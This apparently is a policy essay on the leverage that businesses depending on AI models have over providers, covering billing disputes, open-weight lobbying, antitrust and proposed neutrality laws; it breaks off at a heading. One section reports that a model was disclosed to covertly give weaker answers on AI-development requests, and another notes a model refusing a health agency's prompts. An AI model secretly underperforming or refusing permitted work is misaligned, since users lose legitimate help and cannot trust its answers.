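OpenAI took advantage of the dispute. At the start of May, Altman announced that people could use their ChatGPT subscription in OpenClaw by signing in with their ChatGPT account, in a post reproduced in Tom's Guide's *I followed Sam Altman's tip and signed into OpenClaw*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend*, OpenClaw had 3.2 million users, who could run agents this way for $23 a month.

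On 13 May, Anthropic announced a compromise. From 15 June, subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside tools and automated use of Claude Code. The credit would be $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. VentureBeat (2026) called this an improvement on April's ban but reported that usage would be charged against the credit at API rates and that unused credit would expire each month.

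Users disliked the change at least as much as the ban. Zed estimated that someone who spent a whole $20 plan in an outside tool had been getting $300 to $600 worth of Claude, and would now get $20 worth. The software developer Theo Browne accused Anthropic of disguising a 25-fold cut as free credits. Lydia Hallie, an Anthropic employee, replied that nobody would pay more for their subscription. That was true, and people who mostly used Claude Code would have gained slightly, but the unchanged price did not help anyone who depended on another tool.

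Altman responded by offering new business customers two months of free Codex use. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that many replies to Anthropic's announcement came from people who said they were switching to Codex, though they may not all have done so. Toolmakers did make changes, including Zed, which let users sign in with a ChatGPT subscription on 15 May and presented this as a response to Anthropic's change.

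Anthropic called off the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start. In *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, the company says it has paused the change and that "for now" outside apps still draw on ordinary subscription limits. On 7 October it added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. Unlike the credits announced in May, these came on top of the existing allowance.

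The result is better for subscribers than for the companies that make outside tools. According to OpenClaw's documentation, subscribers can again run it on a Claude plan, usually by letting it operate a copy of Claude Code on the same computer. But Anthropic still forbids developers to put a Claude login in their own apps or send requests through their users' plans, and it reserves the right to enforce this without notice. A start-up that wants to sell a harness must therefore pay API prices or tell its customers to install Claude Code.

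The uncertainty may also have done lasting damage. Steinberger wrote that Cherny had publicly allowed OpenClaw to run through Claude Code, so he spent time building around that, but Anthropic's filters still blocked parts of OpenClaw's instructions. Others in the thread complained that they had to learn the rules from employees' posts on X. Someone who builds a product around such a post is making a relationship-specific investment on very weak assurances.

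### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. Within hours, readers found a paragraph disclosing that Fable would, without telling users, deliberately give weaker answers to requests for help with developing advanced AI models, such as building systems to train them. But when Fable declined to help with hacking or biology, it notified the user and passed the request to a less capable model.

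Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic, so most customers would never have encountered them. Those who did might have spent days looking for their own mistake when the problem was deliberate, and nobody could be certain whether the limits had caused any given poor answer from Claude.

AI researchers and developers objected publicly, and some safety specialists who usually side with Anthropic joined them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of the critics. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said Anthropic had taken away a tool he needed "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep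 using its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for everyone else's.

Anthropic apologised the day after the release and promised to make the limits visible. An older model, Opus 4.8, would answer any flagged request, and the user would see a notice. API customers would get a reason for the refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the limits. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to get right because people can probe it for ways around it. It said a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests.

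If so, the protest may also have led Fable to refuse more legitimate requests, since Anthropic warned customers that they might see more false alarms while it adjusted the filters. The openness still seems worthwhile, because a customer who knows about a refusal can rephrase the request or use another model.

Customers had little chance to try the new arrangement at first, because the export-control shutdown kept Fable offline from 12 June to 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

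Anthropic made the limits visible but kept the restriction. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal altogether. Instead, the company extended it to cheaper models. OpenClaw's documentation for Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model released in September, lists a category of refusals called "frontier_llm". The change also did not address Howard's objection. Meeting it would have required Anthropic to help its competitors or restrict its own research.

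### The campaigns for open-weight models

In July 2026, some of the providers' customers tried to influence the US government. The Trump administration was increasing its scrutiny of Chinese AI companies, one of which, Moonshot, had released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. Start-ups feared a ban on such models.

On 22 July, the Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to oppose a ban on Chinese open-weight AI. Nearly 200 start-ups supported the letters. The association warned that a ban would put hundreds of young companies out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, and it asked for targeted safeguards instead, according to Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open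 Weight AI* described the letters as the first coordinated effort on the issue by Silicon Valley's wider start-up community.

Two days later, a group of much larger companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft, and including Meta and the data company Palantir, published its own letter (Fortune, 2026). The companies warned against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (Chow, 2026). In the copy Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, they argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training one from scratch.

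The letter first had 25 signers. Constantin (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. OpenAI quietly added its name later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* reported that more than 270 organisations, including Google, had signed by 3 August.

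Many of the new signers wanted a competitive market in models for reasons other than protecting themselves as customers. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon earn money whoever developed the model a customer runs, and Meta publishes models itself. Their support gave the start-ups allies with far more influence in Washington. Galbraith would probably have recognised this pattern of one group of large companies restraining another. But the start-ups cannot rely on Nvidia or Microsoft in a dispute over API prices or rate limits, because both also do business with the leading providers.

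OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing the letter. Both had already published open-weight models, and the letter contained no demands on providers. In the version hosted by Microsoft, the signers even accept one of providers' main complaints, calling unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models a legitimate concern to be dealt with by "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". They also acknowledge that developers have little control over a model once they have released its weights. OpenAI's signature is still notable because it had earlier been among the companies favouring curbs on Chinese models.

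It is hard to tell whether the letters changed government policy. No broad ban had followed by November, when two House chairs proposed narrower limits, roughly of the kind the start-ups had said they could accept. But the White House may never have intended a broad ban. In an April memorandum, three months before the letters, it had already distinguished legitimate distillation, which it called important to AI, from the industrial-scale copying it accused Chinese groups of. The letters may have persuaded undecided officials, or simply encouraged officials to do what they already planned.

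The Little Tech Association, funded largely by Y Combinator and its other founding members, has kept lobbying since July, but all its known campaigns have targeted government. It apparently has not yet tried to make Anthropic or OpenAI change a price, a limit or a contract clause, so its success at recruiting members does not show that they would stay together in a direct dispute with a provider.

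### What the protesters won

| Outcome | Policy | Who objected, and how | What changed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | Unity's runtime fee | Game developers switched off its advertising and threatened to change engines | Unity cut the fee, then cancelled it and raised subscription prices | 10 days for the cut, a year for the cancellation |
| Full reversal, at least for now | Anthropic's separate credit for outside tools | Subscribers complained and toolmakers added OpenAI plans | Anthropic paused the change before it began | 33 days |
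| Change of form | Anthropic's cut-off of OpenClaw | Subscribers and OpenClaw's creator complained and turned to OpenAI | Subscribers can use their plans again, but apps still may not offer a Claude login | About 10 weeks until Anthropic confirmed it in writing |
| Change of form | Fable 5's hidden limits | Researchers and developers criticised them publicly | Anthropic made the limits visible and kept them | 1 day |
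| Failure | Reddit's API prices | App makers complained and moderators closed forums | Reddit exempted a few apps and kept the prices | None of the main demands met |
| Failure | Anthropic's January block on tools posing as Claude Code | OpenCode's users complained and some moved to Codex | Anthropic corrected mistaken bans and kept the block | Main demand not met |
| Unclear | A possible US ban on Chinese open-weight models | Start-ups and large technology companies wrote letters | No broad ban by November 2026 | Cannot be measured |

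Of the six protests against companies, two won reversals and two won partial concessions, which is more success than the start-ups' small share of revenue would suggest. However, these are only the disputes that reporters noticed. Suppose providers make 200 changes a year that some customers dislike, and customers protest loudly against ten of them and win five. A list of well-known protests would then show a success rate of 50%, although customers had reversed only 2.5% of the changes.

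The known AI cases also mostly involve programmers who use Anthropic's Claude. They use it heavily, spend a lot of time online and can explain in detail what has gone wrong. A bank or hospital that dislikes a usage rule is more likely to call its account manager. If the provider gives way, nobody else hears about it, so the table may omit private successes as well as failures. For example, Cursor kept its access to OpenAI's models through a private agreement, while Windsurf complained about losing Claude but still had to find other suppliers.

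Competitors' offers could explain some of the results without any protest. Anthropic may have backed off its unpopular billing overhaul mainly because of price competition. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI was reportedly considering steep cuts to its API prices. Raising the cost of outside tools at that moment would have encouraged customers to leave. Anthropic later dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5 too, which fits this explanation.

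But an offer from OpenAI was not enough by itself. OpenAI had welcomed OpenCode's users in January, and Anthropic kept its block. Such an offer may have mattered more in June because Anthropic had more computing power by then, and so less reason to accept losing its heaviest users. VentureBeat reported in May that Anthropic had gained access to Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 AI chips.

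The Decoder suggests that two other pressures that month may have made Anthropic less willing to annoy customers. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing shortly before it released Fable, and losing subscribers would have looked bad to investors. The export-control shutdown also came three days before the new billing was to begin. The protest probably helped, since it showed Anthropic which customers were angry and why, but its effect can't be separated from the effects of these other pressures.

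Anthropic's reversal on Fable's hidden limits is the best evidence that criticism can work without a competing offer. The company changed course within a day, before the government had acted against the model, and OpenAI had made no special offer to the affected researchers that could explain the change. Anthropic markets itself as unusually trustworthy, so an accusation of secret sabotage threatened its reputation even with customers who would never have triggered the limits. The concession was also much easier to make because it left the company's main policy intact.

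Press attention also helped. Fortune and Wired were asking Anthropic about the policy, and Anthropic gave each a statement announcing the change. Reporters could explain in one sentence why a model that secretly gives worse answers is a problem. Few reporters would write about a clause that caps a provider's liability at 12 months' fees, though a start-up could lose far more from that clause than from any of Fable's refusals.

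## Joint bargaining under competition law and proposals for a protective statute

The customers who turned against Unity and Anthropic mostly decided individually whether to complain or leave. They could put more pressure on a provider by agreeing on a maximum price or by leaving together, but in the United States such an agreement can be a crime. Customers therefore need to know what existing law allows before they ask for a new statute.

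### What American customers may do together

Lobbying is the safest kind of joint action. In the 1950s, railways campaigned together for laws that would hurt the truckers who were taking their freight. When truckers sued, the Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) that antitrust law did not forbid the campaign, and extended the principle in *Pennington* (1965). Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, application developers can jointly ask Congress or a state for almost any law, even one that would badly hurt the providers.

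The doctrine does not protect everything people do to influence a government, as *What Encompasses Petitioning?* points out. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington did most of the city's court-appointed work for poor defendants, at $20 to $30 an hour. They agreed to take no new cases until the city paid more, and the city gave in within about two weeks. The FTC brought a case against them, and in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that they had broken antitrust law.

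According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the Court treated the railways and the lawyers differently because the railways wanted a law that would restrain trade, whereas the lawyers restrained trade themselves to get what they wanted from the government. So start-ups may jointly ask Congress to limit API prices, but they may not jointly boycott OpenAI to pressure Congress into doing so.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* that competitors who fix prices break the law even when they are too weak to move the market price. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade, applies to buyers as well as sellers. If 200 start-ups agreed to leave Anthropic together unless it cut its prices, they could not defend themselves on the ground that they bring in only 1.2% of its revenue. Anthropic could sue them for three times its losses.

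Each start-up may still leave a provider on its own and say publicly why, and others may follow as long as they have not agreed to do so. Customers can also share the cost of a lawsuit. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes an antitrust case that alleges harm to paid subscribers.

### Buying groups, contract templates and standards

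Suppose the 200 start-ups form a buying group, add up how many tokens they need and invite the three leading providers to bid. American courts usually judge such a group under the rule of reason, which weighs its benefits against the harm to competition. The group is legally safer if members can still buy elsewhere and if a manager keeps each member's plans from the others. If members only agree on a maximum price and then buy separately, a court would probably treat that as price-fixing.

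The antitrust agencies used to publish rough limits for such groups. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration covered purchasing and included what Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC seek public input for guidance on business collaborations* calls "antitrust safety zones". The main zone covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, but excluded plain price-fixing. Older guidance for health care required a buying group to buy less than 35% of the product sold in the market. The product also had to cost each competing member less than 20% of its revenue, because competitors that share a large cost can more easily match one another's prices.

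The 200 start-ups would easily stay under the 35% limit. But an app that pays $2 million a year for its model would need more than $10 million in revenue to stay under the 20% limit. Many young AI companies would exceed that limit, while a bank would easily stay under it. So the customers that depend most on a model would have had the least protection when they bought it together.

Neither limit is still in force. The agencies withdrew the health-care guidance in 2023 and the 2000 guidelines in December 2024. In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on a replacement, due by 24 April, and they were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A buying group formed in 2026 has to rely on court decisions or ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge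 a plan. A favourable letter would help but would not stop a provider from suing.

An association of customers could also draft a template contract, with clauses on notice, liability and access to data, and let each member decide whether to ask for those clauses. It would risk breaking competition law if members agreed to refuse any contract without them. In 1930 the US Supreme Court ruled that film distributors had acted illegally by agreeing to deal with cinemas only on a standard contract, although the contract's arbitration clause had advantages.

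Adopting common technical standards is probably the most useful thing customers can do without a new law. Suppose a shared format for prompts, tool connections and tests cut the app's cost of switching providers from $600,000 to $200,000. If the app's bill is $2 million a year and its owner plans three years ahead, switching would save money after any price increase above 3.3%, instead of 10%. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to treat the app better, even though nobody had threatened them.

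A standard can also exclude a competitor. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit recruited people to join a private standards body and vote against plastic conduit. Governments often adopted that body's electrical code, but the Supreme Court refused to exempt the campaign from antitrust law as lobbying. Customers who write a standard should therefore let providers and newcomers take part.

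### Exemptions for farmers and small businesses

The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 gives American farmers the kind of help Galbraith thought they needed. It lets them sell their produce through a joint association, which can set the price for all of them. The association must work for its members' mutual benefit and do at least half its business in members' produce. It must also either give each member one vote or limit dividends to 8% a year. The Secretary of Agriculture can intervene if the association raises prices unduly.

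Even if Congress extended the Act to software, it would suit AI customers poorly, because it protects farmers when they sell their produce and AI customers want help with what they buy. It also exempts an association only if all its members are producers. In 1978 the Supreme Court denied the exemption to a chicken-marketing association because some of its members did not raise chickens. Under a similar rule, the Little Tech Association could not bargain for application developers while an investor such as Y Combinator was a member, so the developers would need a separate organisation.

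Australia's exemption is much closer to what businesses that depend on AI models want, because it covers buying as well as selling. Since 3 June 2021, any business with a turnover below A$10 million in the previous financial year has been able to bargain jointly with others against a supplier or customer. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) said this covered more than 98% of Australian businesses. Franchisees of any size can also bargain jointly with their franchisor, and fuel retailers of any size with their wholesaler.

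A group has to send the ACCC a one-page notice, which costs nothing, and give the supplier a copy when it first asks to negotiate. The ACCC's *Collective bargaining class exemption* explains that legal protection then begins automatically and lasts until 30 June 2030, with a review in 2029. The ACCC's public register of these notices shows which groups have formed but not whether they won anything, so it is a poor guide to the exemption's effects.

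The supplier can refuse to negotiate, and the exemption does not cover boycotts. The ACCC's *Collective bargaining class exemption Guidelines* (2021) acknowledge that bargaining can be ineffective when a supplier refuses and the group cannot threaten to stop buying. A group can ask the ACCC for permission to boycott, which it decides case by case. Confidentiality clauses also stay in force, so members may be unable to tell one another what they pay.

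An American version of this rule with the same A$10 million threshold, about US$7 million, would cover the app with a $2 million model bill only if the bill exceeded about 29% of its revenue. Many small start-ups would qualify, but hospitals, banks and large coding tools would not. Application developers could not use the franchise route either, since they trade under their own names. Congress could add a category for customers who buy from the same model provider on standard terms, as Australia did for fuel retailers.

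The ACCC justified the franchise category partly by the control that franchisors have over franchisees' daily work. Model providers have less control over their customers' work, but they do set the contract terms alone. A group that cannot boycott would do little damage if the exemption proved too generous, and bargaining could save a provider money by letting it negotiate a single contract with 200 small customers. But the exemption would win customers little from a provider that has no spare computing power and does not want to negotiate.

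### The Vanderbilt neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a law that would help customers without requiring them to organise. Their sample statute starts with a general conduct rule, modelled on the one for American telephone companies in the Communications Act of 1934. A provider may not discriminate unjustly or unreasonably among similarly situated customers in price, access, speed, rate limits, reliability or model versions. It also may not favour companies it owns, has invested in or has partnered with, or companies that have invested in it. It can still charge more for faster service.

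The draft also bans specific practices:

- bundling a model with a product the customer does not need in order to use it
- giving affiliated companies priority when computing power is scarce
- charging customers for switching or for using several models
- using confidential information from a customer's app to compete with that app
- making access depend on any of these practices

Providers would have to publish their policies on refusing service, their prices and their rules for prioritizing requests. Publishing the priority rules would help customers who now cannot tell a busy server from deliberate mistreatment. Publishing every discount is riskier. When Denmark's competition authority began publishing the actual prices of ready-mixed concrete in 1993, prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, probably because each supplier could see its competitors' discounts and match them. Three leading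 model providers might react the same way. A regulator could get much of the benefit by inspecting discounts privately.

The exceptions let a provider refuse companies that foreign adversaries control or that appear on certain government security lists. They also cover actions it takes to comply with laws and court orders, protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity, and respond to security incidents.

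The draft covers far more companies than the three leading providers. It sets no minimum company size, and its definition of a foundation model is broad enough to include a simple machine-learning spam filter. A start-up that fine-tunes a model and sells access to it could face the same duties as OpenAI. Ramzanali and Rajan deliberately avoided an earlier bill's approach, in which agencies first had to designate the largest platforms, but a revenue threshold would protect small firms without that delay. It is also unclear whether the draft's rules on customers that a provider owns apply to Claude Code, which is Anthropic's own product rather than a separate customer.

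Ramzanali and Rajan leave it to Congress to choose whether the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission or a new agency would enforce the statute, and whether states and private parties could sue. The right to sue would matter a great deal to customers, since franchisees gained little from a federal rule they could not enforce themselves. Without a new statute, the FTC could try to write a neutrality rule under its existing powers, but Ramzanali and Rajan expect that to lead to litigation. States could also legislate, as California did in 2018 with a net neutrality law that an appeal court allowed it to enforce.

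OpenAI's plan to stop supplying Cursor is a harder case under the draft than Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, because OpenAI had a documented complaint. A regulator would first compare Cursor with a similar customer, perhaps GitHub Copilot. Microsoft owns Copilot and has invested in OpenAI, so OpenAI would need a good reason to favour Copilot. OpenAI would answer that the two customers were no longer similar once SpaceX owned Cursor.

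Musk's admission that xAI broke OpenAI's terms would have helped OpenAI, but breaking a contract is not necessarily fraudulent or illegal, and Cursor itself had not broken the terms. The regulator would have had to decide whether OpenAI could have protected itself with monitoring. OpenAI would have had particular trouble defending its decision to withhold Astra, because the draft lists the availability of model versions among the things a provider must offer fairly. Even so, a neutrality case might not have helped Cursor in time, because the draft has no notice period and does not require a provider to maintain supply during a dispute.

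### A dealer-style law

A law modelled on the statutes that protect car dealers would protect a customer's existing relationship with its provider. It could require the provider to have good cause, and to give 90 days' notice and written reasons, before ending a contract or seriously cutting service. It could also let customers take disputes to arbitration and forbid providers from punishing them for joining an association.

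Notice has the clearest benefit. Suppose an app needs 120 days to switch to another model and earns $10,000 a day while it has a working one. With five days' notice, it loses 115 days of income, or $1.15 million. With 90 days' notice, it loses $300,000. The provider gives up only the chance to use that capacity for other customers during those three months.

Written reasons would let a customer correct a mistake, such as a filter that has wrongly flagged a security company as a hacking group. The provider could show sensitive evidence to the arbitrator alone. Arbitration suits this market because a court case can outlast several generations of models, but the customer should be free to refuse it. In 2002 car dealers persuaded Congress to stop manufacturers from imposing arbitration through their contracts, since a supplier that writes the clause can shape the procedure. An arbitrator would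 also need the power to keep the model running until the decision.

Evidence from franchising suggests that requiring good cause to drop a customer is the expensive part of the protection, and it would be more expensive while computing power is short. A legislature could limit the requirement to cases where the provider sells a competing product. Coding tools that compete with a provider's own would then have strong protection, while the provider could more easily drop customers it doesn't compete with. The statute would also have to prevent customers from waiving the protection, because providers would otherwise add a waiver to their standard terms.

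Under New Jersey's definition of good cause, OpenAI would have had to show that Cursor had substantially failed to comply with its contract, which OpenAI did not allege. But dealer laws usually let a manufacturer reject a new owner for good reason. OpenAI cancelled under a clause on changes of ownership, so an arbitrator would have had to judge SpaceX's record as a buyer. OpenAI might well have won. The arbitrator could also have suggested stronger safeguards and continued supply.

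| | Neutrality rule | Dealer-style law |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must justify | Treating similar customers differently | Ending the contract or seriously cutting service |
| Notice | None in the sample statute | 90 days or more |
| A 10% price rise for everyone | Allowed | Allowed, unless it forces customers out |
| A start-up seeking its first contract | Protected | Usually unprotected |
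| Joining an association | Not covered | Protected, but joint bargaining needs an antitrust exemption |
| OpenAI and Cursor | Depends on whether SpaceX's record made Cursor different | Depends on whether OpenAI could reject SpaceX as an owner |

The neutrality rule is better for newcomers, and the dealer-style law is better for customers that have already built their products. A legislature could combine neutrality with notice and a right of association, without a general good-cause rule.

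### What European law covers

The European Union has rules on switching, self-preferencing and unfair treatment by platforms, but most do not cover the relationship between a model provider and an application developer.

The Data Act's rules on switching providers have applied since 12 September 2025. They cover cloud services from raw computing power to finished software, and probably hosted models too, although the Act does not name AI models. A customer that wants to leave has to give no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to help it move, or up to seven months if a faster move is not technically feasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

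The Act gives customers their data in a usable format, which helps an app that wants to take its records and training examples elsewhere. The customer must still rewrite its prompts and test a new model, which made up most of the $600,000 in the invented example. A provider can probably keep a fine-tuned model that contains its own trade secrets. The European Commission reads the Act as allowing penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a customer with a multi-year spending commitment may still find it too expensive to leave. The rules also don't help a customer whose provider drops it, as Constantin noted in Cursor's case.

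The platform-to-business regulation, in force since July 2020, contains much of what a dealer-style law would. A platform must give a business 30 days' notice and its reasons before ending service, with exceptions for legal duties and repeated violations. It must usually give 15 days' notice of new terms. Larger platforms must have an internal complaints system and name mediators. Business associations can sue a platform that breaks the rules.

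That regulation, Europe's closest equivalent to dealer protection, covers search engines and services that connect businesses with consumers, such as marketplaces and app stores. It might protect a shop that sells through a marketplace inside a chatbot, but not a start-up that buys model access for its own legal app. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal the regulation, arguing that newer laws had largely replaced it. A few provisions would remain for some years because other laws refer to them.

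The Digital Markets Act does not fill the gap, because the Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services, as Ramzanali and Wheeler reported in May 2026. The Act still bans Google from favouring its own products in search and on Android phones, which limits how it can promote Gemini there. But it gives app developers who buy access to Gemini, Claude or GPT through an API no general right to equal treatment.

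European buyers have more room to bargain together than American ones. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat joint purchasing as unlikely to cause harm if the members together have no more than 15% of the market where they buy and no more than 15% of the market where they sell. The guidelines also accept that a genuine buying group may threaten to break off negotiations or temporarily stop buying. A group of small European app makers could therefore probably make such a threat legally, while a similar American group might be taken to court for it.

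### What providers would object to

Providers would say that they cannot treat everyone alike when they are short of computing power. A supporter of neutrality could reply that they can cut everyone's usage by the same proportion. If customers and the provider's own apps want 100 million requests an hour and the servers can handle 80 million, each gets 80% of what it asked for. The provider may still sell reserved capacity to customers who pay in advance, provided that competitors can buy it too. Favoritism during a shortage is a real risk. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an FTC investigation which found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve a model provider it had partnered with.

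Dividing scarce computing power equally among customers would sometimes waste it, because a hospital may need answers more urgently than a game does. A good rule would let providers set priorities based on how customers use the model, but not on whether they compete with the provider. Someone would have to check the provider's records to enforce it.

Security is a better reason to give providers discretion. A provider that spots an attack cannot wait 90 days or explain its methods to the attacker. Both kinds of law could let it suspend the account at once and justify the suspension to an independent reviewer afterwards. The Vanderbilt exception gives providers too much discretion because it does not require a proportionate response. A provider that found one real abuse on a competitor's platform could cut off thousands of innocent users.

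The exceptions protect providers less well against copying. An American company that distils a provider's model breaks its contract but may not break any law, so the provider might have to prove deception to cut it off. A statute should let a provider cut off a customer that has copied its models, and require safeguards when the customer's sister company has done so. Providers would have a strong argument against the whole law if it lacked this exception, but if the exception were too broad, they could accuse any customer that trains its own model of copying.

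The draft protects a provider that obeys a law or an order, but a provider that went along with an informal government request, like those in 2026 to release some models in stages, would be giving customers different model versions without that protection. Congress could allow temporary differences that an agency has requested in writing, which would also show customers which agency to complain to.

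Providers could respond to a strict neutrality rule by offering their newest models only in their own products, though withholding all of them would probably cost too much in lost sales. Legislators would therefore have to specify whether a provider may use a model in its own coding tool without selling that model to anyone else.

### Whether AI customers could get such a law

Car dealers and franchisees wanted protection because they had made large investments. Many AI customers have also spent heavily on one provider's models, but they can usually reuse more of their work elsewhere. A dealer who lost a Ford franchise still had the showroom but had no Fords to sell in it. If an app loses access to Claude, its developer can often use another model to offer a somewhat different product. Fewer AI customers may therefore care enough to spend years campaigning for a statute.

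The interests of businesses that depend on AI models are also less alike. Companies that make coding tools fear the providers as competitors, hospitals worry more about reliability, and routing companies want permission to resell. A good-cause rule would benefit established app makers but might leave less capacity for new ones. Nearly all of these businesses could support longer notice and written reasons, so they could agree on a modest law more easily than a strong one.

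Start-ups have little political weight outside a few cities. The banks, hospitals and manufacturers that use AI are in every legislator's district, but a dispute over model access is seldom their main concern. The Little Tech Association is also small. Even if all 240 of its members were among Anthropic's 11,900 larger customers, they would make up only 2% of that group. By the end of 1934, the National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA) had signed up between 71% and 86% of the country's car dealers.

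AI customers have few suppliers, so a law that bound three companies would cover most of the market, much as a dealer law bound three carmakers. This is their clearest advantage over fast-food franchisees, who faced thousands of franchisors. But a few companies can also coordinate their opposition more easily, and these three can afford many lobbyists.

Customers have little protection from reprisal, since Anthropic's standard terms let it end a contract without giving a reason. Dealers were in a similar position when they won their first laws, so weak protection need not prevent a campaign. Customers could let an association speak for them and begin by asking for a right of association. Such a right would burden the public little, and a provider would find it hard to oppose without appearing to want to punish its critics.

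The public has little reason to be angry yet. Programmers cared about Windsurf, but most people had never heard of it. People would quickly become angry if a provider cut off software used by a hundred hospitals, and they might if a sudden price increase forced well-known apps to close. Customers also lack a forum that can bind a provider, but the statute would create one.

Officials' skepticism of antitrust exemptions is another obstacle. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked that providers be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of AI development. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was talking about providers, and customers could argue that joint bargaining would restrain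 the companies he distrusts. But they too would be asking for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

Some legislators are more open to exemptions, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports one attempt to create one. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of experts about cooperation on safety, and almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. Most thought existing law was adequate, preferably with more guidance. They would probably be at least as sceptical of an exemption for bargaining over prices, so a favourable business review letter is a more realistic first aim for a buying group.

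A neutrality law would avoid the argument about exemptions, but Congress would have to pass it over the providers' opposition. States may be easier to persuade, and a large state could change standard terms across the country, as Massachusetts may have done for car dealers. But state campaigns are now riskier because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy.

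AI customers are therefore unlikely to win a full dealer-style law in the next few years. They have a better chance of winning a short law on notice, reasons and retaliation, or a neutrality clause in a wider AI bill, especially if a provider has just cut off a customer and harmed people outside the software industry. A serious campaign could also improve providers' practices before any law passes. Carmakers improved their cancellation procedures after two sets of hostile hearings, and a model provider could easily promise 90 days' notice to keep legislators from considering a stricter rule.

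## Whether customers would press for safer AI or for fewer restrictions

If businesses that depend on AI models gained more influence over providers, they could demand better testing or models that refuse fewer requests. Their choice would depend largely on who pays when something goes wrong.

### What customers gain from each policy

If Claude misreads loan files for a week, the bank that relied on it has to redo the work and may owe its borrowers money. The bank therefore wants reliable models, honest documentation of their weaknesses, prompt notice of incidents, protection for its data, and a provider that pays for its mistakes. The public wants these things too, because the same errors harm borrowers.

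Customers have less reason to support limits on what a model will do. They lose a sale when it refuses a request, while much of the harm that the refusal prevents would fall on other people. Suppose a stricter filter would cost an app $10,000 a year in lost sales. Without the filter, there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $50 million of damage to strangers. The expected damage is

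*$50 million ÷ 1,000 = $50,000 a year*

so the public is better off with the filter. But if the company behind the app has only $2 million, it cannot lose more than that, and the accident costs it an expected $2,000 a year. It would rather do without the filter. A hospital group that could pay the whole $50 million would want it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986: people who cannot pay for the harm they cause take too little care to prevent it.

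Application developers and regulated deployers such as banks and hospitals may therefore want different things. A bank has more to lose in court than a start-up with little money, and regulators can punish the bank even if nobody sues. The bank can also wait a few months for a new model without losing many depositors. The start-up competes on what its product can do, and a user whose request fails may try another app the same day.

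Neither kind of customer has much reason to worry about the most serious risks. If a stranger uses a model to design a biological weapon, a court is very unlikely to hold a hospital liable just because it uses the same model. As a customer, the hospital gains almost nothing from a safeguard that would have stopped the stranger.

Regulated deployers may also want fewer refusals in their own field. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission. A filter that makes sense for anonymous users can get in the way of people whose job is to study diseases, so loosening a restriction for one customer does not always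 make the public less safe.

Customers' interest in privacy can also conflict with safety. Anthropic's version of Claude for national security agencies gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The agencies have good reasons for secrecy, but the more thoroughly a customer shields its data from the provider, the harder it is for the provider to notice misuse.

### Standards that customers have raised

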